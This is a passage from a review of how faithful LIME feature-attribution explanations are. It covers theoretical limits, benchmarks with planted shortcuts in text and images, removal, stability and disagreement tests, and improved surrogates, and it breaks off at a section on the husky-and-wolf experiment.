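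The theorem does not apply if the classifier is itself in *G*, because *d*(*f*, *G*) is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, it follows almost directly from the definition of *d*(*f*, *G*). It means that asking for the best explanation of a prediction makes no sense until someone specifies the neighbourhood, which a typical LIME list omits. It does not imply that a LIME explanation is inaccurate in the neighbourhood it was made for.

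Han and colleagues add that LIME only partly fits their framework. LIME's surrogate takes ones and zeros even when the classifier takes continuous values, such as ages. The two functions then have different inputs, so the surrogate is not strictly an approximation of the classifier. Han and colleagues also know of no implementation of LIME that tests the surrogate on held-out perturbations, as is standard in machine learning. Without such a test, a surrogate may match the classifier well on the perturbations it was fitted to but badly on others.

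### What an explanation rules out

An accurate explanation can still be nearly useless if it would have been the same for almost any classifier. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible classifiers.

Suppose a user knows only that the classifier belongs to some set of functions *F*. If the user learns its output for one input, *x*₀, they can rule out every function in *F* that gives a different output for *x*₀. If they also learn the explanation, they can rule out any remaining function that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one function that the output did not.

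To be informative, an explanation must also narrow the possible functions to a less complex set, as measured by Rademacher complexity. This quantity is large if the set usually contains a function that closely matches randomly assigned labels on the data points. If a set can match any such labels, knowing that the classifier belongs to it is little help in predicting what the classifier will do on other points.

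Their main result on gradients is that if *F* contains all differentiable functions, the gradient at *x*₀ is not informative. In outline, the reason is that a function may have any slope at *x*₀ and then bend sharply, so the slope there gives no information about the function's value even a short distance away.

Gradients become informative if the functions in *F* have limited slopes and limited curvature. Suppose there is a single feature, and the slope never changes by more than 0.1 when *x* changes by 1. The output and slope at *x*₀ then predict the output one unit away to within 0.05. If the slope can change by up to 10 instead, the prediction is only accurate to within 5, which is useless for a probability. Günther and colleagues show that explanations also become informative if the provider guarantees that they hold throughout a region around *x*₀, not just at *x*₀.

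Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other methods. SHAP, for example, is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. They conclude that local post-hoc explanations of complex black boxes provide no "tangible information whatsoever". They also doubt that these explanations, in their current form, would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation.

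The proof does not strictly cover LIME. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as an approximate gradient, but they analyse the exact gradient. They argue that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation derived from it. LIME instead computes its coefficients from the classifier's outputs at some distance from the input *x*₀, so for a random forest they can be large even though the gradient at *x*₀ is zero. With text there is no gradient to approximate, because a word is either present or absent. Garreau and von Luxburg note that, with tabular data, binning removes the obvious link with the gradient. The proof applies most closely to LIME when the user turns binning off and chooses a narrow kernel.

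A similar result probably still holds for LIME's default version for tabular data, though Günther and colleagues do not prove it. LIME's coefficients are averages over many perturbations, and a function that can bend arbitrarily sharply can take almost any values at a limited number of data points while hardly changing those averages.

Their conclusion is also stronger than their definition supports. An explanation can rule out many functions and still not be informative in their sense. If "sneeze" has a coefficient of 0.3, the flu model's output is higher on average when "sneeze" is present, which rules out every function for which this is false. That may be all a doctor wants to know, but she cannot work out what the model will output for the next patient without knowing how smooth or simple the model is.

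Another negative result, a theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), does not apply directly to LIME. Günther and colleagues summarise it as showing that feature attributions often fail as tests of a classifier's properties in general settings. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline output, and linear if its explanation for the sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. LIME is linear but not complete, because its surrogate need not match the classifier even on the input being explained.

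### Whether the bad cases are rare

Most of these negative results show that an explanation can fail, but not how often it does. Failures may be less common in practice, because trained classifiers are not chosen to make LIME fail and training may favour fairly smooth functions. Garreau and von Luxburg's work gives this objection some support. When they applied their formula for linear functions to a smooth but non-linear model of Boston house prices, it roughly predicted LIME's coefficients. In their later paper, they also point out that the misplaced credit in trees is less visible in tables with many columns, because an input is less likely to share a bin with a distant region where the output is high.

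But that reassurance depends on how many columns the tree uses. Suppose the table with age and blood pressure had eight more columns that the tree did not use. At the default settings, the same formula would give the patient's age a coefficient of 0.25, slightly more than before. Real tables often contain many columns, only a few of which matter.

Some of LIME's failures don't require an unusual classifier. The coefficients that vanished with five bins belonged to a linear function, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed linear functions partly because they are so simple, and they guess that LIME's faults will get worse with more complicated ones.

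Günther and colleagues cite evidence from image classification that the gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, whereas people can often make sense of the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to the image. This fits their theory and suggests that training alone does not guarantee enough smoothness. They propose that developers disclose how robust or simple a classifier is along with its explanations, because a user who sees only the list of features cannot tell a good case from a bad one.

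The same-function argument would hold even if all these failures were rare, because it applies to every classifier, including those for which LIME's coefficients are exactly right.

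## Tests on classifiers whose decision rule is known

The formulas for LIME's coefficients cover classifiers simple enough to analyse on paper, such as linear functions and small trees. For more complicated classifiers, researchers can run experiments in which they know which features the classifier uses, and compare those features with the explanation. They can limit the classifier to a few features, plant a cue in the training data that it has to learn, or set a network's weights by hand. Some of these studies tested LIME, while others tested only rival methods, so their findings apply only partly to LIME.

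### LIME's own test

Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to separate positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. They used decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of a few features into a probability. They limited each prediction to at most ten words and treated the words it depended on as the correct explanation. LIME could also list ten words. They scored it by recall, the share of the correct words that appeared in its list, averaged over 400 test reviews.

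LIME's recall was above 90% for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Suppose a tree returns "positive" if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, but some of LIME's perturbations remove both, which can reveal their effect.

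Recall falls only when LIME omits a feature the classifier used. If a prediction depended on four words, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The test also did not cover the sizes of the coefficients, which can mislead even when the list of features is right.

LIME's success on these classifiers may not carry over to complex ones. The tested classifiers' inputs recorded only which words a review contained, so deleting a word still left a normal input. A network that reads words in order receives broken sentences when words are deleted, and it may respond to them in ways it never would to a real review. The tested classifiers also used at most ten words per review, so a ten-word explanation could list them all, whereas a network's output may depend a little on every word in the text.

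In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. Each appeared in 10% of the training examples from one class and 20% from the other, but in 10% of the test examples from both classes, so it was useless for classifying the test data. They trained pairs of random forests that were about equally accurate on data where the artificial features were still predictive, but whose accuracy on the test data differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy, then chose the forest that relied on such features less. Across 800 runs, LIME led the simulated user to the better forest more often than the greedy method did. However, the simulated user always recognised artificial features, which a real user may not.

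### Planted shortcuts in text

When a classifier's decision rule is unknown, it is hard to tell which of two conflicting explanations is right. For one film review classified by BERT, a language model, a gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the text and LIME gave it the lowest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to argue for tests with planted rules. They tested LIME and three types of gradient method on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence.

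The training data contained planted shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right class but have no proper connection with the task. Each shortcut consisted of invented words absent from the original texts. In the simplest version, one invented word indicated class 0 and another indicated class 1. In a harder version, these words counted only if a third invented word was also present. In the last version, both words appeared, and whichever came first decided the class.

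Bastings and colleagues inserted the shortcuts into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and added them to the training data. They then tested the networks on texts where only the shortcut could give the answer. Networks trained with the copies were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so no other words in those texts could have helped.

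An explanation scored well if it ranked the invented words above all others. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. A configuration includes choices such as whether to explain probabilities or raw scores. LIME users must also choose whether to delete words from the text or replace them with a placeholder.

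LIME could get a perfect score on the last shortcut without showing the rule. Removing either word destroys the cue, so LIME can rank both at the top, but this ranking doesn't show that their order decided the class. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words because explanations of this kind can only score words. They doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

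### Planted cues in images

A classifier may ignore a planted cue if the original features are good enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), a later paper by Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes a test that prevents this. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, kept each label with probability *r* and switched it otherwise. With *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so a classifier that uses only the birds should be right about half the time. They then altered every image in one of the relabelled classes, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre, so that the alteration was the only reliable way to tell the classes apart.

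Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. With 200 test images, a classifier that ignored the alteration would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching that accuracy. Nearly all the attribution should therefore fall in the area where the alteration could appear.

None of the five methods tested, including LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. Random attribution would have averaged 40% there. The share in the altered area should have risen as a network's accuracy rose during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. Zhou and colleagues also tested explanations of text classifiers, but not LIME's.

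This measure is harsh on LIME because it adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients, which means many small errors can count as much as a large one. Suppose an image has 51 patches of equal size. The patch with the watermark has a coefficient of 0.5, and each of the others has a coefficient of 0.01 because of sampling noise. A user would see at once that the watermark mattered, but only half the total attribution falls on it.

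The methods also often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent, even though the networks used both as evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily cover a watermark but can't easily add one. It may therefore mislead a user about why the network put an image without a watermark in the other class. Blur causes a similar problem, because covering a blurred patch with a flat colour doesn't make it sharp. LIME's perturbations therefore can't show how the network would respond to the same image in focus.

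*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a comparable asymmetry in how SHAP attributes a network's outputs to its internal features. It tested SHAP and other methods, but not LIME, on 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52 when it removed something.

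Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, looked for the opposite mistake, giving credit to features that hardly matter, but did not test LIME. They pasted objects, such as dogs, into scenes, such as bamboo forests, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. An explanation should therefore give a dog much more credit in the object network than in the scene network, but Guided Backpropagation gave similar credit in both.

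In a further test, Yang and Kim added a dog to each image and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without the dog. Most of the methods still highlighted the dog in over 80% of the images, with plain gradients among the exceptions. LIME might avoid this error because it measures changes in the output. But covering the dog with a flat patch doesn't restore the scene behind it, so the output could still change.

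### Cues that nobody is looking for

The experimenters in all these tests knew which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the person checking a classifier does not know the cue. It tests four gradient methods, a method based on user-defined concepts and a method that finds influential training images, but not LIME.

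Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed a network as reliant if the cue switched more than 85% of these predictions to the class it was paired with in training, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

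When people know what to look for, the gradient methods can reveal visible cues, such as tags and stripes, in images that contain them. The methods were less effective for blur, and they sometimes highlighted a cue even when the network was a normal one that did not use it. If the images being explained did not contain the cue, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones.

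That last problem probably affects LIME too, since its explanation of an X-ray without a tag cannot include the tag. LIME is less likely to produce the false alarms, because it gives a part a coefficient near zero if removing that part does not change the output.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. No explanation enabled participants who had not heard about the cues to detect that a network relied on them. Even when participants knew about possible cues, only the concept method helped, and only with visible cues. This limits what can be concluded from LIME's best-known success, exposing a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, because snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf.

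### A network with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand instead of training it, so they knew exactly what rule it followed. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and outputs the most common of those colours. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter.

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on this network and found that the result depended on how the software divided the image into patches. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and most of the relevant pixels receive it. With patches drawn by the Felzenszwalb algorithm, LIME failed at a pass mark of 0.5. With quickshift, the LIME package's default, it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6. With SAM, a large neural network that outlines objects, it passed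 at both marks.

The classifier was the same each time. All the pixels in a patch share one coefficient, so when a patch covers both a coloured square and some background, the background gets the same coefficient as the square. With an ordinary photograph and a trained network, nobody knows in advance which boundaries matter.

Other methods were just as sensitive to their settings. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, a dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. A version of SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Some benchmarks would miss sign errors. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which includes LIME in a controlled benchmark for tabular data, converts every attribution to its absolute value before comparing methods.

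### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LIME and other methods for "explanatory inversion", in which an explanation reflects the output instead of the features behind it. They trained models on artificial data with simple rules, then added a misleading feature to the test data only. For example, a small language model learned to identify sentences that contain "apple" or "banana", and the test sentences in this class usually contained "peach" as well. The model had no chance to learn to use "peach", so a good explanation should give that word no weight.

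Their inversion score is

*IS* = √((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) / 2)

*R* is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when that feature changes. *F* is the average effect of removing a feature, weighted by the attributions. Zero is the best score. The misleading feature raised LIME's score from 21.8% to 39.9% for a random forest on tabular data and from 53.8% to 62.1% for images. For text, the score barely changed, from 58.0% to 58.5%.

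These percentages are not error rates, because a correct explanation can have a high inversion score. Suppose an explanation correctly gives all the credit to one word, and removing that word lowers the probability by 0.2. *F* is then only 0.2, so the inversion score is at least 57%. *R* is also difficult to interpret. It seems that an attribution should change in step with a feature's effect, yet a high *R* makes the score worse. At one point, Tan and colleagues write that a higher *R* means less inversion, which contradicts their formula.

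For the tabular data, they also compared the attributions directly with the correct answer, using a measure on which 100% is a perfect match. The misleading feature lowered LIME's score by about four to five points, for example from 85.9% to 81.4% for the random forest. LIME explains one row at a time and cannot detect that a feature follows the output across the test set, so the drop needs another explanation. The models may have responded slightly to the new values. A language model that has learned about apples and bananas might likewise respond to "peach", and an explanation that gave the word some credit would then be accurate.

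Tan and colleagues propose reducing any attribution that varies when small changes to the input leave the prediction the same. This correction lowered LIME's inversion score in every case. However, in three of the five comparisons, the misleading feature raised the corrected score more than it had raised the original.

### Whether the classifier learned the planted rule

A classifier may learn a different rule from the one the experimenter planted. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images whose class was meant to depend on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. An accurate explanation would have left out the centre, so it would have been scored as wrong against the planted rule.

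A classifier may also use cues besides the planted one. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier data set of dog and bird images in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had treated the background as the correct explanation, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both.

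They randomised the labels so that the planted alteration was the only useful cue. They also accepted attribution anywhere in the area where an alteration could appear, to allow for networks that use only part of that area or the absence of an alteration. As a result, their test cannot catch an explanation that highlights the wrong part of the area.

Bastings and colleagues answered the worry about other cues with comparison networks, which performed at chance. Adebayo and colleagues used a weaker check, which shows that a cue can change a prediction but not that the network uses nothing else. They nevertheless treat an explanation as correct only if it attributes the prediction entirely to the cue, which may be too strict for an X-ray that also contains genuine medical signs.

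Confusing the classifier's rule with the rule behind the data causes a similar problem. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME and SHAP explanations with the rules used to generate simulated data. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Equally accurate models could also produce very different explanations. Among the characteristics of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the mismatches. LIME may still have described the models correctly, since each model may have found its own way to predict the outcome. But the results count against treating explanations as evidence about the data, as about 42.5% of the 181 studies using LIME or SHAP reviewed in the paper did.

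A benchmark's correct answers may also not suit every method. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of data sets paired with models, calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline input. Even if LIME's numbers were accurate averages over its perturbations, they could differ from these attributions.

Zhang and colleagues know which rule their network follows because they set its weights by hand, but they acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network. They present their test as a way to find unreliable methods, and passing it does not prove a method reliable. Yang and Kim describe their benchmark as an easier test than real images, and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too, but one that passes might not succeed elsewhere.

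This argument is convincing for a watermark that fits inside one patch, because few real cues would be easier for LIME to find. It is less convincing for blur, which may be harder for LIME to find than a natural cue such as an animal's head. Tests with planted cues also don't cover deliberate deception, even though someone can build a classifier whose LIME explanation hides the feature it uses.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain a real model, they train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights it. This would test LIME with the developer's own images, patches and settings, but only for the kinds of feature that the developer thought to plant.

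## Tests on classifiers whose decision rule is unknown

Most classifiers that people want explained contain no planted cue, and nobody knows their decision rule. Researchers can still test an explanation indirectly by removing the features it ranks highest and seeing how the output changes, running the method again to see whether the ranking changes, or comparing the ranking with one from another method.

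### Removing the top features

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) defined two removal scores for ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the top-ranked features are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score.

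Suppose a classifier starts every text at a 0.4 probability of being positive. In "superb acting in this film", "superb" adds 0.4, "acting" adds 0.1, and the other words add nothing, so the probability is 0.9. An explanation ranks "superb" first. Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

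Both scores depend on how many features count as "top". A deletion curve avoids this choice by removing features one at a time, most important first, and plotting the probability after each step. In the example, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.4 and stays there. The average height of the curve, called the area under it, is 0.47. Removing the words in the opposite order would give 0.83, so a smaller area means a better ranking.

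Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied these tests to a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another and, in a separate task, how urgently an invented emergency patient needs care. The table gives comprehensiveness for LIME and for a random ranking on 100 inputs, averaged over removals of between 1% and 50% of the words. Delaunay tried both deleting the words and replacing them with a placeholder.

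| Task | LIME, deleted | Random, deleted | LIME, placeholder | Random, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three answers | 0.663 | 0.195 | 0.577 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, true or false | 0.569 | 0.156 | 0.475 | 0.234 |
| Triage, three answers | 0.464 | 0.056 | 0.406 | 0.111 |
| Triage, true or false | 0.455 | 0.052 | 0.405 | 0.086 |

LIME did much better than the random ranking in every row. The areas under its deletion curves were between 0.15 and 0.40, compared with 0.51 to 0.67 for the random ranking. On the triage notes, its sufficiency scores were slightly negative, which means the top words alone gave a higher probability than the whole note. Delaunay attributes this to the neutral filler sentences in the notes, which made the model less certain.

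This is good evidence that LIME's top words mattered to this model's output. But the test closely resembles LIME's own procedure, which also deletes words and records how the output changes. A high score shows that LIME can predict the effect of further deletions. It is weaker evidence that LIME can predict the effect of other changes, such as rewording a sentence.

Removal tests can also miss a feature that the model uses. In an example from Delaunay, a triage note contains two signs, either of which is enough to make the case urgent. Removing one lowers the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a third, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943 because it was close to 1. An explanation that correctly ranked this sign first would get a comprehensiveness of less than 0.05. Measuring the fall in log-odds helps in this case, but not if one sign can replace the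 other completely, as with "superb" and "moving" in the earlier tree.

### A score that stayed flat

A removal score is hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested LIME and SHAP on classifiers that predict the level of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The data had 253 records and 83 features, and the audit covered 30 test cases. Their fidelity score is

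*F*ₖ = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* features)| / |*f*(*x*)|

They removed a feature by replacing its value with the average. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the score was about 0.62 for both LIME and SHAP, whether they removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence. They think removing features changed its output by roughly the same fraction whichever ones they chose, so the score could not separate good explanations from bad ones.

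The results could also be read more favourably, as a sign that LIME and SHAP both found the only three features that mattered. A score of 0.62 means that replacing three features changed the output by 38% on average, and replacing another 79 hardly changed it further. Removing three features at random would help to decide between the two readings, but the published results include no such comparison.

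The formula also gives a high score when removing the features changes the output little, yet Ralinirina and colleagues treat a high score as the mark of a good explanation. For a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 with three features removed, and they conclude that these features were important. By the formula, removing them changed the output by less than 2%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. Their overall "Trust Score", which averages fidelity and stability, still ranks LIME above SHAP for this network, at 0.812 to 0.729.

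### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing words leaves broken sentences, so a fall in probability may mean that the model has lost useful information or only that it is reacting to a strange input.

The placeholder columns in the table suggest that the second effect is real. Comprehensiveness for the random ranking was higher with the placeholder than with deletion in all four rows. Most of the randomly chosen words presumably carried little information, so the increase probably came from the placeholder itself, a symbol that, according to Delaunay, does not appear in the pre-training of models of this type. With the placeholder, LIME's lead over the random ranking shrank in every row, for example from 0.47 to 0.28 in the first, but remained large.

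Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to get round the problem. The tester explains every input in the training and test data, replaces the top-ranked features of each with an uninformative value, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered training data. Inputs with missing parts are normal for this new model. If its accuracy on the altered test data falls further than after random removals, the top-ranked features must have held information that the remaining ones could not supply.

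The retrained model may use different features from the original, though. The table described earlier records body weight in both kilograms and pounds. If the original classifier used only the kilograms, a correct explanation would rank that column first. With that column removed, the retrained model would learn from the pounds and be just as accurate, so ROAR would score the correct explanation as worthless. ROAR measures how much a feature is needed to predict accurately from the data, not how much one trained classifier depends on it. It is also slow with LIME. At the ten minutes per image that Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016, explaining 10,000 training images would take 69 days.

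Another approach keeps the original model but allows only realistic perturbations. Data in tables must often follow explicit rules. For example, a record of network traffic cannot have an average packet length above its maximum, and a connection that doesn't use TCP cannot carry TCP flags. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LIME with a version that repairs each perturbation to satisfy such rules. The comparison covered four data sets and three types of classifier that detect network attacks.

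To measure faithfulness, they replaced top-ranked features with averages and calculated the correlation between attribution size and the drop in the true class's score. A negative correlation means that features with larger attributions tended to matter less. Switching to the rule-respecting version raised the correlation in five of the 12 comparisons, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. The sign changed in five comparisons, four times from positive to negative and once from negative to positive. For the neural network on one data set, the correlation fell from 0.49 to −0.30.

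The audit shows that whether LIME is judged faithful can depend on which perturbations it uses. It does not establish that ordinary LIME was credited for its behaviour on impossible records, because the measurement replaces features with averages, which may also produce impossible records. The new version also samples its perturbations differently, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the effect of the repairs alone. They also do not give the run-by-run results needed to judge whether a correlation of −0.05 differs from zero.

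They also prove that if a method queries only valid records, it must give the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on all valid records. In the example with two weight columns, a repair rule would keep the kilograms and pounds consistent, so LIME could no longer identify which column the classifier read. Finding that out requires records with mismatched weights, even though such records get in the way of learning how the classifier will classify real patients.

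### Stability

LIME perturbs the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different lists of important features. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each input and counted how often each feature reached the top three. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" were the top three every time. The lists were less consistent for a random forest trained on artificial data.

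El-Mahmoud and colleagues made similar repeated runs in their audit of network classifiers. Ordinary LIME chose the same top features every time in six of the 12 settings. In the other six, the overlap between runs averaged about 0.31, where 1 means identical lists. With the rule-respecting version, the overlap averaged about 0.58 in both groups, so the perfect repeatability depended on how LIME made its perturbations. It also did not guarantee faithfulness, since the faithfulness correlations in the six perfectly repeatable settings ranged from 0.19 to 0.66.

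A second kind of stability test changes the input slightly. El-Mahmoud and colleagues made small changes to records to mislead a neural network, repaired the altered records, and compared the explanations before and after. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations give the features the same relative weights and 0 when they are unrelated. With changes of at most 1% of each feature's range before repair, the similarity averaged 0.70 for SHAP and 0.04 for LIME. When the changes were 30 times larger, LIME's similarity was 0.19.

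An explanation should change when the classifier's behaviour changes, so low similarity between explanations is not always a fault. But if changes in behaviour were the cause, larger changes to the input should make the explanations less similar, as they did for SHAP, whose similarity fell to 0.04. LIME's similarity was low whatever the size of the change, which is hard to explain as a response to the network. Random sampling may be part of the cause, although LIME's top features had been identical from run to run on two of the four data sets.

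### Stable but wrong

Sampling more perturbations makes LIME's coefficients more repeatable, but it doesn't remove any error built into the method, so repeatable coefficients can still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three features to divide the data into six groups, and each group had its own rule based on three features. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain one point in each group. In several groups, LIME kept choosing the features that divided the data over those in the group's own rule. For a point in one of these groups, they then drew the perturbations from a range one-tenth as wide, and LIME found the three features that mattered there.

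The first lists were wrong about the rule near each point, though they may have described a wider region reasonably well, where changing a dividing feature would make a different rule apply. The rule used in the experiment must also have differed from the published one, which would put every point in the same class. The features lie between 0 and 1 and the published coefficients are all 1, so the weighted sum can never be negative.

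In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people rated high-risk. They call the explanations trustworthy because the same five features, including race and age, came up consistently for both people. But LIME's mistake on the artificial data was to favour the same features in groups that had different rules. The forest may well have relied on race, but the repeated runs mostly rule out sampling noise as the reason LIME listed it.

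Explanations can also be stable because the surrogate is too simple to follow the model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) explained a neural network trained on California house prices. Explanations from a linear surrogate had an average similarity of 0.999 between runs, but the surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation in the network's outputs. In the Madagascar audit, SHAP's results were most stable for XGBoost, where the importance values for some records were all zero and therefore did not vary.

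### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the features for the same neural network on one of the network-traffic data sets. The rank correlation was −0.137, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

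LIME and SHAP often measure different things, because they define a feature's contribution differently and use different perturbations. Their feature rankings can therefore conflict without either being wrong. If both measured the same thing, at least one of the conflicting rankings would have to be wrong. A user who sees only the two rankings can't tell whether one method has failed.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when they share assumptions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 on three data sets between versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. Both versions used the same rule to choose their reference, and the researchers do not count the agreement as an independent check.

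### Surrogates that fit better

Many variants of LIME try to improve local fidelity, usually by changing where the perturbations fall or by replacing the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) does both in HF-LIME, a method for tabular data. Ordinary LIME draws perturbations widely and gives the distant ones less weight. HF-LIME picks a random direction from the input and then a distance, so the kernel determines where the perturbations fall instead of how much they count. Its surrogate can bend, unlike a linear one, because it adds up terms such as max(0, age − 60), which is zero up to age 60 and rises afterwards.

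Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five data sets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. For each explanation, they compared the surrogate's output with the classifier's on 50,000 new points near the input. HF-LIME's typical error (the root mean squared error) was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. It was 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier variant that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate.

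LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling. Part of the improvement may be due to the test, which used new points from the same kind of distribution as the perturbations used to fit LEMON and HF-LIME. The remaining errors could be large. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, the typical error on a probability was 0.287 for HF-LIME, compared with 0.985 for LIME.

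Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual splits instead of yes-or-no ones. On the California data, the neural tree reproduced 96% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 30% for the linear surrogate, and its explanations were only slightly less stable. It fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of eight data sets. The exception was house prices from Ames, Iowa, where the linear surrogate scored 0.865 for fit and the neural tree 0.713.

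These results concern the surrogate's predictions, but the user usually sees a list of numbers derived from the surrogate. In HF-LIME's published formula, a feature's number comes from the coefficients of all the terms that contain it. The coefficient of max(0, age − 60) would therefore count towards the number for age in a 40-year-old patient's explanation, although the term is zero for her. So the surrogate could match the classifier perfectly and still produce a misleading list.

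The neural tree's close fit on the California data also doesn't show that the network itself works by branching.

### Dependence and computation

If removing a feature makes the predicted probability fall sharply, the classifier's output depends on that feature, at least for that input and that way of removing it. The test can show this even when the classifier's decision rule is unknown. A small fall is harder to interpret, because another feature may have compensated for the removal.

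Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes how a model turns inputs into outputs from how its internal mechanisms work. Removal tests provide evidence about how inputs affect outputs, but they can't settle how the internal mechanisms work because, like LIME, they use only the classifier's outputs.

Suppose a program checks a triage note for a seizure, and checks for dangerously low blood pressure only if it doesn't find one. If a note mentions both, the program never checks the blood pressure. Yet its comprehensiveness scores and deletion curves are identical to those of a program that always makes both checks, and LIME attributes both programs' outputs partly to the blood pressure. A record of the checks each program ran would show the difference.

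## What people learn from explanations in experiments and in practice

An explanation may do well in tests on the classifier yet teach its readers very little, so researchers also run experiments to test what readers learn. Ribeiro and colleagues ran several when they introduced LIME, and one has become the standard example of what the method can do.

### Huskies and wolves

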